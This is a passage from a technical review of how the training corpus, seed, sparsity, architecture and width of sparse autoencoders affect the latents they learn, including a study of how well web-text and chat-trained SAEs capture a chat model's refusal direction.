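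Larger SAEs used their extra latents in both ways Michaud and colleagues describe. A group of latents about earthquakes appeared in the 4-million and 34-million SAEs but had no counterpart in the smallest one. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of the SAE's corpus. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's training data, and they say they cannot tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in Sonnet's matters. A concept that is rare in both might lack a latent because it adds little to the SAE's average loss (a low p_i), or because the model itself represents it only weakly (a low s_i). Separating these explanations requires training SAEs for the same model on different text.

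### Concepts that appear together

Which latents form depends on which features occur together, as well as on how often each occurs. Suppose that in some corpus all French text consists of recipes and all recipes are in French, and that the model represents French and cookery by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Training then favours a single latent pointing midway between them, because it reconstructs each French recipe with an activity of 1.41, while separate latents would need a total of 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that if two features always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Adding French news or English recipes to the corpus would help separate the two features, but adding more French recipes would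 not.

It does not take perfect co-occurrence to produce a combined latent. Suppose that the SAE can afford only two latents for these concepts, and compare a dictionary of French and cookery with one of French and French recipes. Leaving out the small effect of shrinkage, the losses on each kind of token are:

| Token from | Latents for French and cookery | Latents for French and French recipes |
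|---|---|---|
| French text that is not a recipe | λ | λ |
| A French recipe | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| A recipe in another language | λ | 0.5 + 0.71λ |

With λ = 0.1, the French-recipe latent lowers the loss by about 0.059 on each token of a French recipe, but raises it by 0.47 on each token of a recipe in another language, which it reconstructs badly. It therefore gives the lower average loss once French recipes outnumber other recipes by more than about eight to one. The same two directions in the same model can thus produce a cookery latent from one corpus and a French-recipe latent from another.

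If every recipe in the corpus is in French, the French-recipe latent has no disadvantage, and it forms however rare French recipes are. The French latent then stays inactive on these recipes because the French-recipe latent already supplies the French direction, which is the absorption described earlier.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and isolated its cause in a small experiment. They trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four features at right angles, one present on 25% of examples and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the 5% features occur only alongside the 25% feature, keeping its frequency at 5%. The common feature's latent kept the right decoder vector but stopped activating whenever the rarer feature was present,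 and the decoder vector of the rarer feature's latent became a sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents did not change. The features' directions, their overall frequencies and the number of latents were the same in both runs, so only co-occurrence can explain the difference.

The same thing happens in language models. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent's contribution sharply reduced the model's ability to give the word's first letter. Removing everything except its "starts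 with S" component had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones.

Changing the training corpus can change which words are common enough to have their own latents. An SAE trained on medical text might have a latent for "sepsis" and therefore a "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "sepsis". The "starts with S" latent of an SAE trained on web text could have a nearly identical decoder vector and still be active on different words.

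*HiPACE* uses the word "absorption" for something else, the replacement of several specific latents by one general latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, in which apple, banana and pear share a common direction and each adds a component of length α of its own. If k members of the family are present on one token, separate latents reconstruct it exactly at a cost of λk, where λ is now the price of each active latent. A single fruit latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The fruit latent is cheaper when

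$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5, λ must be at least 0.5 when two fruits are present and about 0.31 when five are. When only one is present, separate latents are always better. Text in which related concepts appear together, such as shopping lists, should therefore favour general latents, while text that mentions them one at a time should favour specific ones.

The condition compares only these two extremes, and a real SAE can mix them. On artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, and in the other four they kept a general latent alongside specific ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that decoder vectors in Pythia 160M follow the predicted pattern across families of related nouns. They chose that test after finding that their preregistered measure depended mostly on family size, but the result then held on families they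 had set aside.

### Too few latents, or too few active at once

The SAE in the absorption experiment had a latent for every feature. An SAE for a language model probably never does, and the features without latents affect the ones that have them. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the extreme case of two features and one latent.

A latent that tracks feature A can reconstruct activations better if its decoder vector also includes a little of feature B, which often occurs with A. Suppose the latent has an activity of 1 whenever A is present, and B is present on 20% of those tokens and never without A. If the decoder vector is A + mB, the squared error is m² on 80% of the tokens and (1 − m)² on the other 20%. The average error is lowest at m = 0.2, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a decoder vector pointing exactly along A. In the trained SAE, the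 latent's component along B was about a quarter of its component along A.

If B also appears without A, the decoder bias, which is added to every reconstruction, can supply B's average level there. The latent then has to account only for the difference that A makes:

$$m = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

This matches what Chanin and colleagues found in their other experiments. When the two features were independent, the latent pointed along A alone and the bias took on B. When B was more common with A than without it, the latent gained a positive component of B, though a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent this. When B was less common with A, the latent gained a negative component of B, and a stronger penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents recovered both features in the correlated cases.

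Both probabilities in the formula depend on the corpus, so two corpora will tilt the same latent in different directions. One extra component changes the cosine little, but a concept can have many companions. Suppose a concept raises the probability of 25 others by 20 percentage points each in web text, and of 25 different ones by the same amount in chat, and none of the 50 has a latent. If all the directions are at right angles, the two SAEs' latents for the concept have a cosine of only 0.5. They would count as unshared under a threshold of 0.7, although the model represents the concept the same way in both cases.

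Wider SAEs reduce the problem but don't remove it. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to existing SAEs, continued training, and measured how much further the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones than along random directions. This difference shrank greatly as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents, but was still above zero at the largest width.

Even an SAE with enough latents mixes features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made artificial data from five features, each present on 40% of examples, so two were present on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE moved away from the correct solution even though training started there. The latents for the other four features each gained a component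 of the correlated feature, positive or negative depending on the sign of the correlation.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, to compare a trained SAE with one built from the true features, allowing each an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower loss, and they prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. The low L0 affected every latent in the trained SAE, most strongly those for the most frequent features. Raising L0 to the right value later in training did not fully repair the damage. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also produced mixed latents, but many of the others were still correct.

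This makes it harder to compare SAEs trained on different corpora, because the right L0 depends on how many concepts a typical token involves, and that may differ between legal contracts and casual chat, for example. Two SAEs with the same L0 could then differ partly because that L0 suits one corpus better than the other. Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. For SAEs trained on the Pile with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents were most useful for classifying text at an L0 of around 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

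### A larger test with known features

Most of these experiments use between two and 50 features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a much larger artificial dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve from 40% down to 0.05%, and about 34 features are present at a time. Roughly two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only when its general one does, and there are weak correlations between features throughout the dataset. The standard test deliberately trains SAEs with only 4,096 latents, too few for each feature to have its own.

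If only frequency mattered, such an SAE should cleanly learn about 4,096 of the most common features. None of the five designs tested did so. Each latent was scored as a detector for the feature its decoder vector matched best, using F1, which combines how many of the latent's activations are correct with how many of the feature's appearances it catches. The best average was about 0.88, from Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller sets of latents within the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own. Simple classifiers with access to the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1 scores, as expected if SAEs improve their reconstructions by mixing features that occur together.

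The rarest feature in this benchmark appears once in 2,000 examples, whereas the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for concepts thousands of times rarer. The benchmark is therefore useful for studying mixing among fairly common concepts, but provides little evidence about which very rare ones get a latent. David Chanin is the first author of all four toy-model studies on absorption, hedging, L0 and SynthSAEBench, and all of them build their data from features that are straight directions. If language models' features have other shapes, SAEs may fail in further ways that these experiments cannot detect.

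### An older example from sound

Sparse coding showed the same dependence on data long before anyone applied it to language models. Zhao notes that SAEs use the same mathematical template as earlier work on images and audio, with a network's activations in place of pixels or sound waves. In *Efficient coding of natural sounds* (2002), Michael Lewicki used independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse coding, to look for sets of filters (short waveforms) that could describe brief snippets of sound efficiently.

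In Lewicki's experiments, animal calls produced long filters that each covered a narrow band of frequencies, much like the components of a Fourier transform. Environmental sounds, such as snapping twigs, produced brief filters more like wavelets, which locate a sound more precisely in time than in frequency. The method used as many filters as there were samples in a snippet, enough to reproduce any sound exactly, so the difference came from the statistical structure of the sounds rather than a shortage of filters. Lewicki also trained on a combination of the classes, and only that mixture gave filters whose bandwidths varied with frequency as those of auditory nerve fibres do.

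## A controlled comparison: web text, chat text and the refusal direction

Lewicki's experiment has a close counterpart in language models. In 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy published *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the source of the Qwen comparison mentioned earlier. The project began after Krzyzanowski looked in a Gemma Scope SAE, trained on pretraining text, for the direction that controls whether Gemma 2 2B refuses a harmful request, and found it spread over many latents. Nanda suggested training an SAE on chat data instead.

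### Two autoencoders, each tested on both corpora

For the main comparison, Kissane and colleagues trained two ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat at layer 13 of 24, where earlier work had found an effective refusal direction. One SAE used the Pile, which represents web text here, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both had 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens and identical hyperparameters, including the sparsity penalty.

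Both corpora used the chat format, but each Pile document took the place of a user's message and had no reply after it, while the conversations included the chatbots' replies. The replies were not essential, since another SAE, trained on 100 million tokens of users' messages alone, also beat the Pile SAE on many of the refusal tests described below.

On the standard measures, each SAE did better on its own kind of text:

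| SAE training corpus | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

On chat text, the Pile SAE left 24.6% of the variance unexplained and the chat SAE left 18.8%, so the Pile SAE's squared error was about 30% larger, even though it used 18 more latents per token. On Pile text, the chat SAE's error was about 35% larger than the Pile SAE's. Loss recovered shows little of these differences, since it stays between 93% and 98% throughout, but the increase in loss on Pile text was more than twice as large with the chat SAE as with the Pile SAE. Each figure comes from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, so small differences may be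 noise.

Someone choosing an SAE by these numbers could reasonably use the Pile SAE to study a chatbot. It is a little worse than the chat SAE on conversations, but nothing in the table suggests it would miss anything important.

### A direction known in advance

Explained variance is averaged over all the text, so it doesn't show whether an SAE has found a particular feature that the model uses. To test that, researchers need a target whose importance they have established without an SAE. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

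Kissane and colleagues computed this direction for Qwen from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They took the activation at the last token before the model's reply and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \bar{x}_{harm} - \bar{x}_{safe}$$

They then ran the same activations through each SAE and took the difference between the average reconstructions. The decoder bias is the same in both averages, so it cancels and leaves

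$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \mu_i\,d_i$$

Here d_i is the decoder vector of latent i, and μ_i is the latent's average activity on harmful instructions minus its average activity on harmless ones. A latent with averages of 2.0 and 0.5 contributes 1.5 times its decoder vector, and one that is equally active on both contributes nothing.

The first measure was the cosine similarity between r and its reconstruction, r̂. The second was the relative error, ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖², which also accounts for length. Length matters because ReLU SAEs tend to shrink their latents' activations. A reconstruction that points in exactly the right direction but is 20% too short has a cosine of 1 and a relative error of 0.04. The chat SAE was clearly better on both measures.

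### One chat latent against 32 from the Pile

An SAE could reconstruct r accurately by adding up hundreds of small contributions, but a researcher would learn little from reading their labels. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested how closely a few latents could approximate r. They ranked each SAE's latents by the absolute value of μ_i and kept the decoder vectors of the top k. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of those vectors closest to r. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to get closer to r than the chat SAE did with one.

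If a single latent's decoder vector has cosine c with r, the lowest relative error it can reach is 1 − c², for example 0.51 if c were 0.7. Thirty-two latents with orthogonal decoder vectors could together reach the same error with a cosine of only about 0.12 each. So the Pile SAE may still contain the refusal direction, split across many latents that each align with it too weakly for anyone to recognise.

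The ranking may also make the Pile SAE look worse than it is, because the latents whose activity differs most are not always the ones whose directions combine best. In fact, the Pile latent that pointed closest to r was not among its top three, which are shown here with those of the chat SAE:

| SAE | μ | Where the latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | Chat markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
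| Chat | 0.92 | The same place, often when the request is sexual |
| Chat | −0.79 | Chat markers at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 1.18 | Chat markers, but often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and sometimes chat markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Chat markers at the end of a harmless instruction |

Both SAEs have a latent for the end of a harmless instruction, but only the chat SAE has an obvious one for the end of a harmful request. The Pile latent closest to r was often active on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues interpret it as a coarser latent for references to harm. They explain the difference with the frequency argument from the previous section, that the Pile contains plenty of harmful text but few harmful *instructions*. They describe their labelling as shallow.

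The closest latent in the chat SAE also proved more effective than its Pile counterpart at changing whether the model refused.

### Base or chat model, web or chat text

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and its developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions. Kissane and colleagues used this to set up a contest between the corpus and the model. They trained two more SAEs on activations from the Qwen1.5 0.5B base model, with the same two corpora, the same chat format and the same hyperparameters. On its own training corpus, each of the four SAEs looked about equally good:

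| Source of activations | Trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M | Trained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | L0 57, explained variance 81.2% | L0 63, explained variance 80.8% |
| Base model | L0 54, explained variance 80.1% | L0 56, explained variance 79.3% |

The target for all four SAEs was the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed this direction more faithfully than the SAE trained on 400 million activations from the chat model with Pile text, even though the first SAE had never received an activation from the chat model. It also had a latent closer to the refusal direction than any in the other SAE.

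This comparison is the study's best evidence because changing the corpus had a larger effect than another change that one would expect to matter. The original comparison showed that chat text helps, but any change to an SAE's training might alter the result somewhat.

The extra SAEs also make luck a less likely explanation. Three SAEs trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the same Pile SAE did: one on the chat model with full conversations, one on the chat model with only users' messages, and one on the base model. A lucky run for one chat SAE can't explain all three results, although an unlucky run for the Pile SAE still could.

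The base and chat models are very similar. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, earlier work by the same team, found that an SAE trained on either of these Qwen models works well on the other. The base model also refuses some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and that in Qwen1.5 0.5B the same direction controls refusal before and after fine-tuning. One commenter on that paper adds that Qwen 1.5's pretraining data is unknown but probably wasn't unfiltered web text. The corpus therefore mattered more than a fairly small difference between models. A base model trained only on data from before ChatGPT's release, such as LLaMA 1 7B, would be a harder test.

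Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found the same ordering in a related measurement on six larger models. They trained TopK SAEs on base models with web text, then varied the test text and model. Switching from web text to chat raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3. Neither change had much effect on the two Qwen2.5 models, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in those models' pretraining data. If they are right, Qwen is an unusual family for comparing base and chat models.

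### Larger models and other SAE designs

The main limits, which Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, are that they used one small model and one SAE design, and trained a single SAE per condition without varying the seed or the sparsity penalty. Later work has largely addressed the first two.

The nearest replication is in an appendix to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). They trained JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope further on LMSYS-Chat-1M. For the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between the true and reconstructed refusal directions rose from 0.86 to 0.98. Yeo and colleagues call this slightly higher fidelity, but by the 1 − c² formula, the error remaining after correcting the length falls from 26% to 4%.

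This extends the result to another model family and another SAE design, but it isolates the effect of the corpus less well. The original SAEs had been trained on the base model's activations, so the extra training may have adapted them to a new model as well as to new text. There was also no comparison with an equal amount of extra training on web text.

The Gemma results also support the idea that web-text SAEs spread the refusal direction across many latents. The original Gemma Scope SAE reached a cosine of 0.86 using all its active latents. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the direction in the same model from a limited number of latents, using a web-text SAE of their own with 65,536 latents. The best combination of eight latents reached 0.30, and 64 latents reached only 0.51. Their SAE was twice as wide as the Qwen ones and was trained on five times as much data, so the direction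 can be spread out even without a narrow dictionary or a short training run. They didn't run this test on an SAE trained on chat text.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a research update that came closer to the original design. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which is about 18 times the size of the Qwen model. They started with SAEs that, like the Pile SAE, were trained on the chat model's activations on pretraining documents formatted as user messages. They compared these with SAEs trained from scratch on chats and SAEs fine-tuned on chats. They measured how well individual latents detected harmful intent in a prompt, rather than how well the SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction.

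Both kinds of chat training produced better latents for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues say this matches the earlier result, but Nanda and Conmy worked on both projects, so it is not an independent replication. None of the latents did as well as a simple linear classifier on the raw activations, which was almost perfect. Fine-tuning on chats closed only about half the gap.

In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on seven Llama and Qwen models, using about 41 million tokens each. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, GPT-4o gave high interpretability scores to 10.2% of latents from an SAE trained on chats and 7.0% from one trained on the Pile. For a ReLU SAE on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the reconstruction error on special tokens such as chat markers was about 13 times larger after training on the Pile than after training on chats.

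That last figure probably exaggerates the effect of the text. Li and colleagues describe adding the chat format to conversations but not to Pile documents, so the Pile SAE's training data may have contained almost no chat markers. Kissane and colleagues avoided this problem by formatting both corpora. Li and colleagues also found that the way they fed conversations to the model mattered more than the switch from the Pile to chats. When they processed each conversation separately instead of joining unrelated ones into blocks, the share of highly rated latents rose from 10.2% to 21.1%.

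### The missing seed baseline

None of these comparisons reports how much the result varies between seeds on a fixed corpus. The seed overlaps that Paulo and Belrose measured don't directly apply, because they count matching latents across whole dictionaries, while Kissane and colleagues score a single direction. A suitable baseline would be the spread of that score across, say, five Pile SAEs and five chat SAEs, with only the seed varying within each group.

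The DeepMind work offers a partial substitute. Smith and colleagues trained chat SAEs from scratch and from different existing SAEs, sometimes resetting a share of the latents first. All of these did about equally well at detecting harmful intent, and better than the SAEs trained on pretraining documents. It is unlikely that every variant did better by chance. Still, a seed effect could account for part of the gap in the Qwen study, and more runs would be needed to tell how much.

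### Is the refusal direction a fair target?

An SAE trained on chats has an obvious advantage here, because chatbots refuse requests in conversations and Kissane and colleagues measured the refusal direction on chat prompts. The Pile SAE might well have done better on a direction that matters for legal citations or HTML, as the cross-evaluation on Pile text suggests. The study is therefore good evidence that the corpus changes what an SAE represents well, but it can't show that chat text gives a better list of the model's features overall. The later tests of refusal and harmful intent share this limit.

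The advantage doesn't seem to come from near-copies of the test prompts, at least in Gemma 2 9B. When Smith and colleagues added their classifiers' training prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning data, the results didn't change significantly. An SAE can also improve on chats without getting worse on web text. After the extra chat training, Yeo and colleagues' SAEs did less damage to the model's predictions on the Pile at four of the five layers they tested.

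More fundamentally, the refusal direction r may not be one feature. It contains every average difference between the two sets of instructions, which could include topic and tone as well as the decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several refusal-related directions that are geometrically distinct but have much the same effect on how often a model refuses. They differ mainly in the style of refusal they produce, such as citing a policy or asking for clarification.

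*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an SAE trained on a base model's activations on general text to decompose the refusal direction of the instruction-tuned version. It ranked latents partly by how much more active they were on refusals than on wrong answers. The direction split into seven latents for ways of speaking, including apology, official-sounding deference and the first person. Only one produced the usual opening word of a refusal. The study didn't include a chat-trained SAE, so we can't tell from it whether training on chat text would have merged these latents.

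That possibility complicates the comparison between one chat latent and 32 Pile latents. Harmful requests, apologies and polite refusals tend to occur together in chatbot conversations, and SAE training favors combining features that occur together. The chat SAE's single latent could be a merger of such features, like the French-recipe latent in the earlier example, while the Pile SAE keeps some of them separate. The chat latent could equally be a real feature that the Pile SAE splits because harmful requests are so rare in its corpus.

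Closeness to r is also an imperfect measure of how much a direction controls the model's behaviour. Galichin and colleagues' combination of 64 web-text latents had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, but removing the combination weakened refusals about as much as removing the refusal direction did.

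## Corpus compared with seed, architecture, sparsity and width

The refusal experiments show that the corpus matters, but not whether it matters more than a researcher's other choices. Seonglae Cho compared these choices in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) and concluded that the corpus changes an SAE's latents more than the seed, architecture or sparsity does. The results support that ranking for one small model, but they are weak evidence about larger models and don't measure which choice gives the better SAE.

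### Cho's comparison of 73 autoencoders

Cho trained 73 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, most of them at layer 8 of 12. The baseline was a TopK SAE with 16 active latents per token, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Cho changed one setting at a time from this baseline. The other corpora were the Pile, RedPajama (another large mixture, mostly web text) and TinyStories (synthetic children's stories in very simple English). Cho applied the best-match rule to decoder vectors, with a fixed cosine threshold.

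The bracketed figures in the table come from repeating a comparison with TinyStories instead of OpenWebText. The SAEs in the corpus and architecture comparisons had 12,288 latents.

| Setting changed | SAEs compared | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| Corpus | TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| Corpus | TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15% |
| Corpus | OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
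| Corpus | The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Sparsity | 16 and 64 active latents | 43% (33%) |
| Sparsity | 16 and 32 active latents | 55% (50%) |
| Sparsity | 32 and 64 active latents | 56% (43%) |
| Architecture | TopK and BatchTopK | 54% (43%) |
| Architecture | TopK and JumpReLU | 57% (43%) |
| Architecture | JumpReLU and BatchTopK | 60% (45%) |
| Seed | 12,288 latents | 55% (56%) |
| Seed | 6,144 latents | 66% (71%) |
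| Seed | 3,072 latents | 83% (71%) |
| Width | 3,072 latents matched to 12,288, and the reverse | 89% and 26% (78% and 22%) |
| Width | 6,144 latents matched to 12,288, and the reverse | 73% and 39% (77% and 41%) |
| Width | 3,072 latents matched to 6,144, and the reverse | 89% and 47% (80% and 43%) |

Fewer than 30% of latents matched between any two corpora, while at least 43% matched after any change of architecture. On OpenWebText, changing the architecture gave about the same overlap as changing the seed.

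In the width comparison, 89% of the small SAE's latents have a match in the large one, but only 26% of the large SAE's latents have a match in the small one. Most of this gap comes from the difference in size, since the small SAE's 3,072 latents can provide separate partners for at most a quarter of the large SAE's 12,288. The matched latents number 2,741 in the small SAE and 3,141 in the large one. Because 3,141 exceeds 3,072, some latents in the large SAE must have the same partner, as happens when a broad latent splits into narrower ones.

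Width makes less difference than anything else in the table, measured by the share of the smaller SAE's latents that have a match. Of the latents in the 3,072-latent SAE, 89% had a match in the SAE four times as wide, compared with 83% in another SAE of the same size with a different seed. The wider SAE has four times as many candidates, which makes a match easier to find, but widening an SAE still seems to keep most of the old latents and add new ones.

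The latents added by widening an SAE are less reproducible. Cho found that the overlap between seeds fell from 83% to 55% in wider SAEs, although the number of matched latents rose from about 2,600 to 6,700. Cho had expected the overlap to rise, on the theory that a large enough dictionary would contain every feature. Cho suspects that width changes how general or specific the latents are, and that there are many ways to divide a broad concept into narrow ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives similar results for another family of SAEs under one-to-one matching. The overlap between seeds was 92% at 512 latents, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. About 73% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger dictionary.

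### How far the ranking can be trusted

Cho allowed several latents to match the same partner, which inflates the overlaps. This matters for the width comparison but probably not for the corpus comparison. Any pair that passes the threshold under one-to-one matching also passes under Cho's rule, so one-to-one matching could only lower the 24% to 29% overlap for ordinary corpora. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used one-to-one matching, found 52% to 54% overlap between seeds on the same model, close to Cho's 55%.

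Three of the five corpus comparisons involve TinyStories, which is an extreme choice because an SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn latents for legal citations or computer code. The other two involve RedPajama, and each uses only one SAE per corpus. Cho left out the comparison of OpenWebText with the Pile because the Pile contains OpenWebText. That comparison would have been useful for showing how much overlap in latents remains when two corpora are nearly the same.

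Cho lists the same seed for the RedPajama SAE, the Pile SAE and several of the SAEs used to compare architectures, so these SAEs probably started from identical weights, which can inflate the overlap between them. If each SAE had its own seed, the overlaps between corpora and between architectures might both be lower. The corpus and architecture figures can still be compared fairly with each other, because shared starting weights probably affect both. Comparing either with the 55% figure for seeds is less fair, because those SAEs started from different weights.

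The range of architectures was also narrow, since TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU differ mainly in how they choose the cut-off for active latents. Cho didn't include ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty or Matryoshka SAEs, which differ much more from these three. Smaller changes can matter too. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) tested BatchTopK variants that differ in how they score latents to choose which may be active. Their latents had an average best-match cosine of about 0.72 with those of ordinary BatchTopK, and they agreed less across seeds. Comparing corpora as different as TinyStories and RedPajama, but only similar architectures, makes the corpus more likely to appear to have the larger effect.

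The reliance on GPT-2 small is the most serious weakness. Cho and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with two seeds on each of five models, using 100 million tokens for most models and 150 million for the largest. On web text, the overlap between seeds was about 53% for GPT-2 small, 58% for Llama 3.2 1B, 41% for Gemma 2 2B, 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. Since 90% of latents in Llama 3.1 8B have no match even on the same corpus, changing the corpus can lower the overlap by at most 10 percentage points. An experiment like Cho's on that model would have shown that the seed mattered far more than the corpus.

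The size of the seed effect also depends on the corpus. For Pythia 2.8B, Cho and colleagues found that two seeds shared 29% of their latents when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated itself, 22% on each of two instruction datasets, and 13% on FLAN, a third instruction dataset. For Pythia 1.4B, the seeds shared 71% on each of the first three corpora and 61% on FLAN. These models had no instruction training, and Cho and colleagues think SAEs become less stable on text unlike what the model has learned. With two seeds per corpus, the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the drop for FLAN appears in both models, so a single figure may not describe the seed effect even for one model.

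### Too little training can look like a corpus effect

An overlap of 10% between seeds may mean that the SAEs had not finished training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much the amount of training data matters. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, using text from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. As the text streamed through each model, they kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activations, giving training sets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They compared each smaller run with the 500-million-token SAE under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

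| Share of latents that match the 500-million-token SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

For BatchTopK on Gemma, ten times as much data raised the overlap by 27 percentage points. In Cho's study, the overlap was 55% when the seed changed and 24% to 29% when one ordinary corpus was replaced with another, a gap of about the same size. This comparison is rough because the models and matching rules differ.

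Reconstruction hardly changed over the same range. For a Gemma BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and 80 active per token, loss recovered was 97.9% at 5 million tokens, 98.5% at 50 million and 98.7% at 500 million. As with the Qwen SAEs, loss recovered understates the difference, since the unrecovered share of the loss was about 60% larger at 5 million tokens than at 500 million. But loss recovered would still give little reason to train beyond 50 million tokens, even though fewer than a third of the latents at that point closely match those of the longer run.

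Few latents in the short runs were entirely unrelated to the final ones. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder chose the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but the average cosine between matched decoder vectors was only 0.45. Latents matched at that level may represent different things. In one pair of ReLU latents with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the label for the short run's latent described medical topics such as cancer, while the label for its partner described mathematical expressions and code.

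In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both latents have the same index, such as 2782. This would almost never happen by chance with at least 16,384 latents to choose from, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights, and fresh seeds would give lower overlaps. It is also unclear whether the amount of data or the amount of training made the difference. Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of training steps fixed, but also that training uses each selected activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000, so the smaller runs may have had far fewer updates.

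An SAE whose training stops early can have latents far from those it would eventually learn. Suppose web text and chat would both lead to the same dictionary after enough training. Two SAEs, one trained on each corpus and stopped at 50 million tokens, could still share few latents because each would be some way from that dictionary. A researcher who compared them would wrongly conclude that web text and chat produce different latents.

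A mixed corpus can produce the same error less obviously. If 10% of a 500-million-token corpus is chat, the SAE has only 50 million tokens from which to learn chat concepts, while an SAE trained on chat alone has 500 million. Some of the difference between their chat latents might disappear if the first SAE trained for longer. If the corpus had a lasting effect, the difference would level off above zero as both SAEs trained on more tokens.

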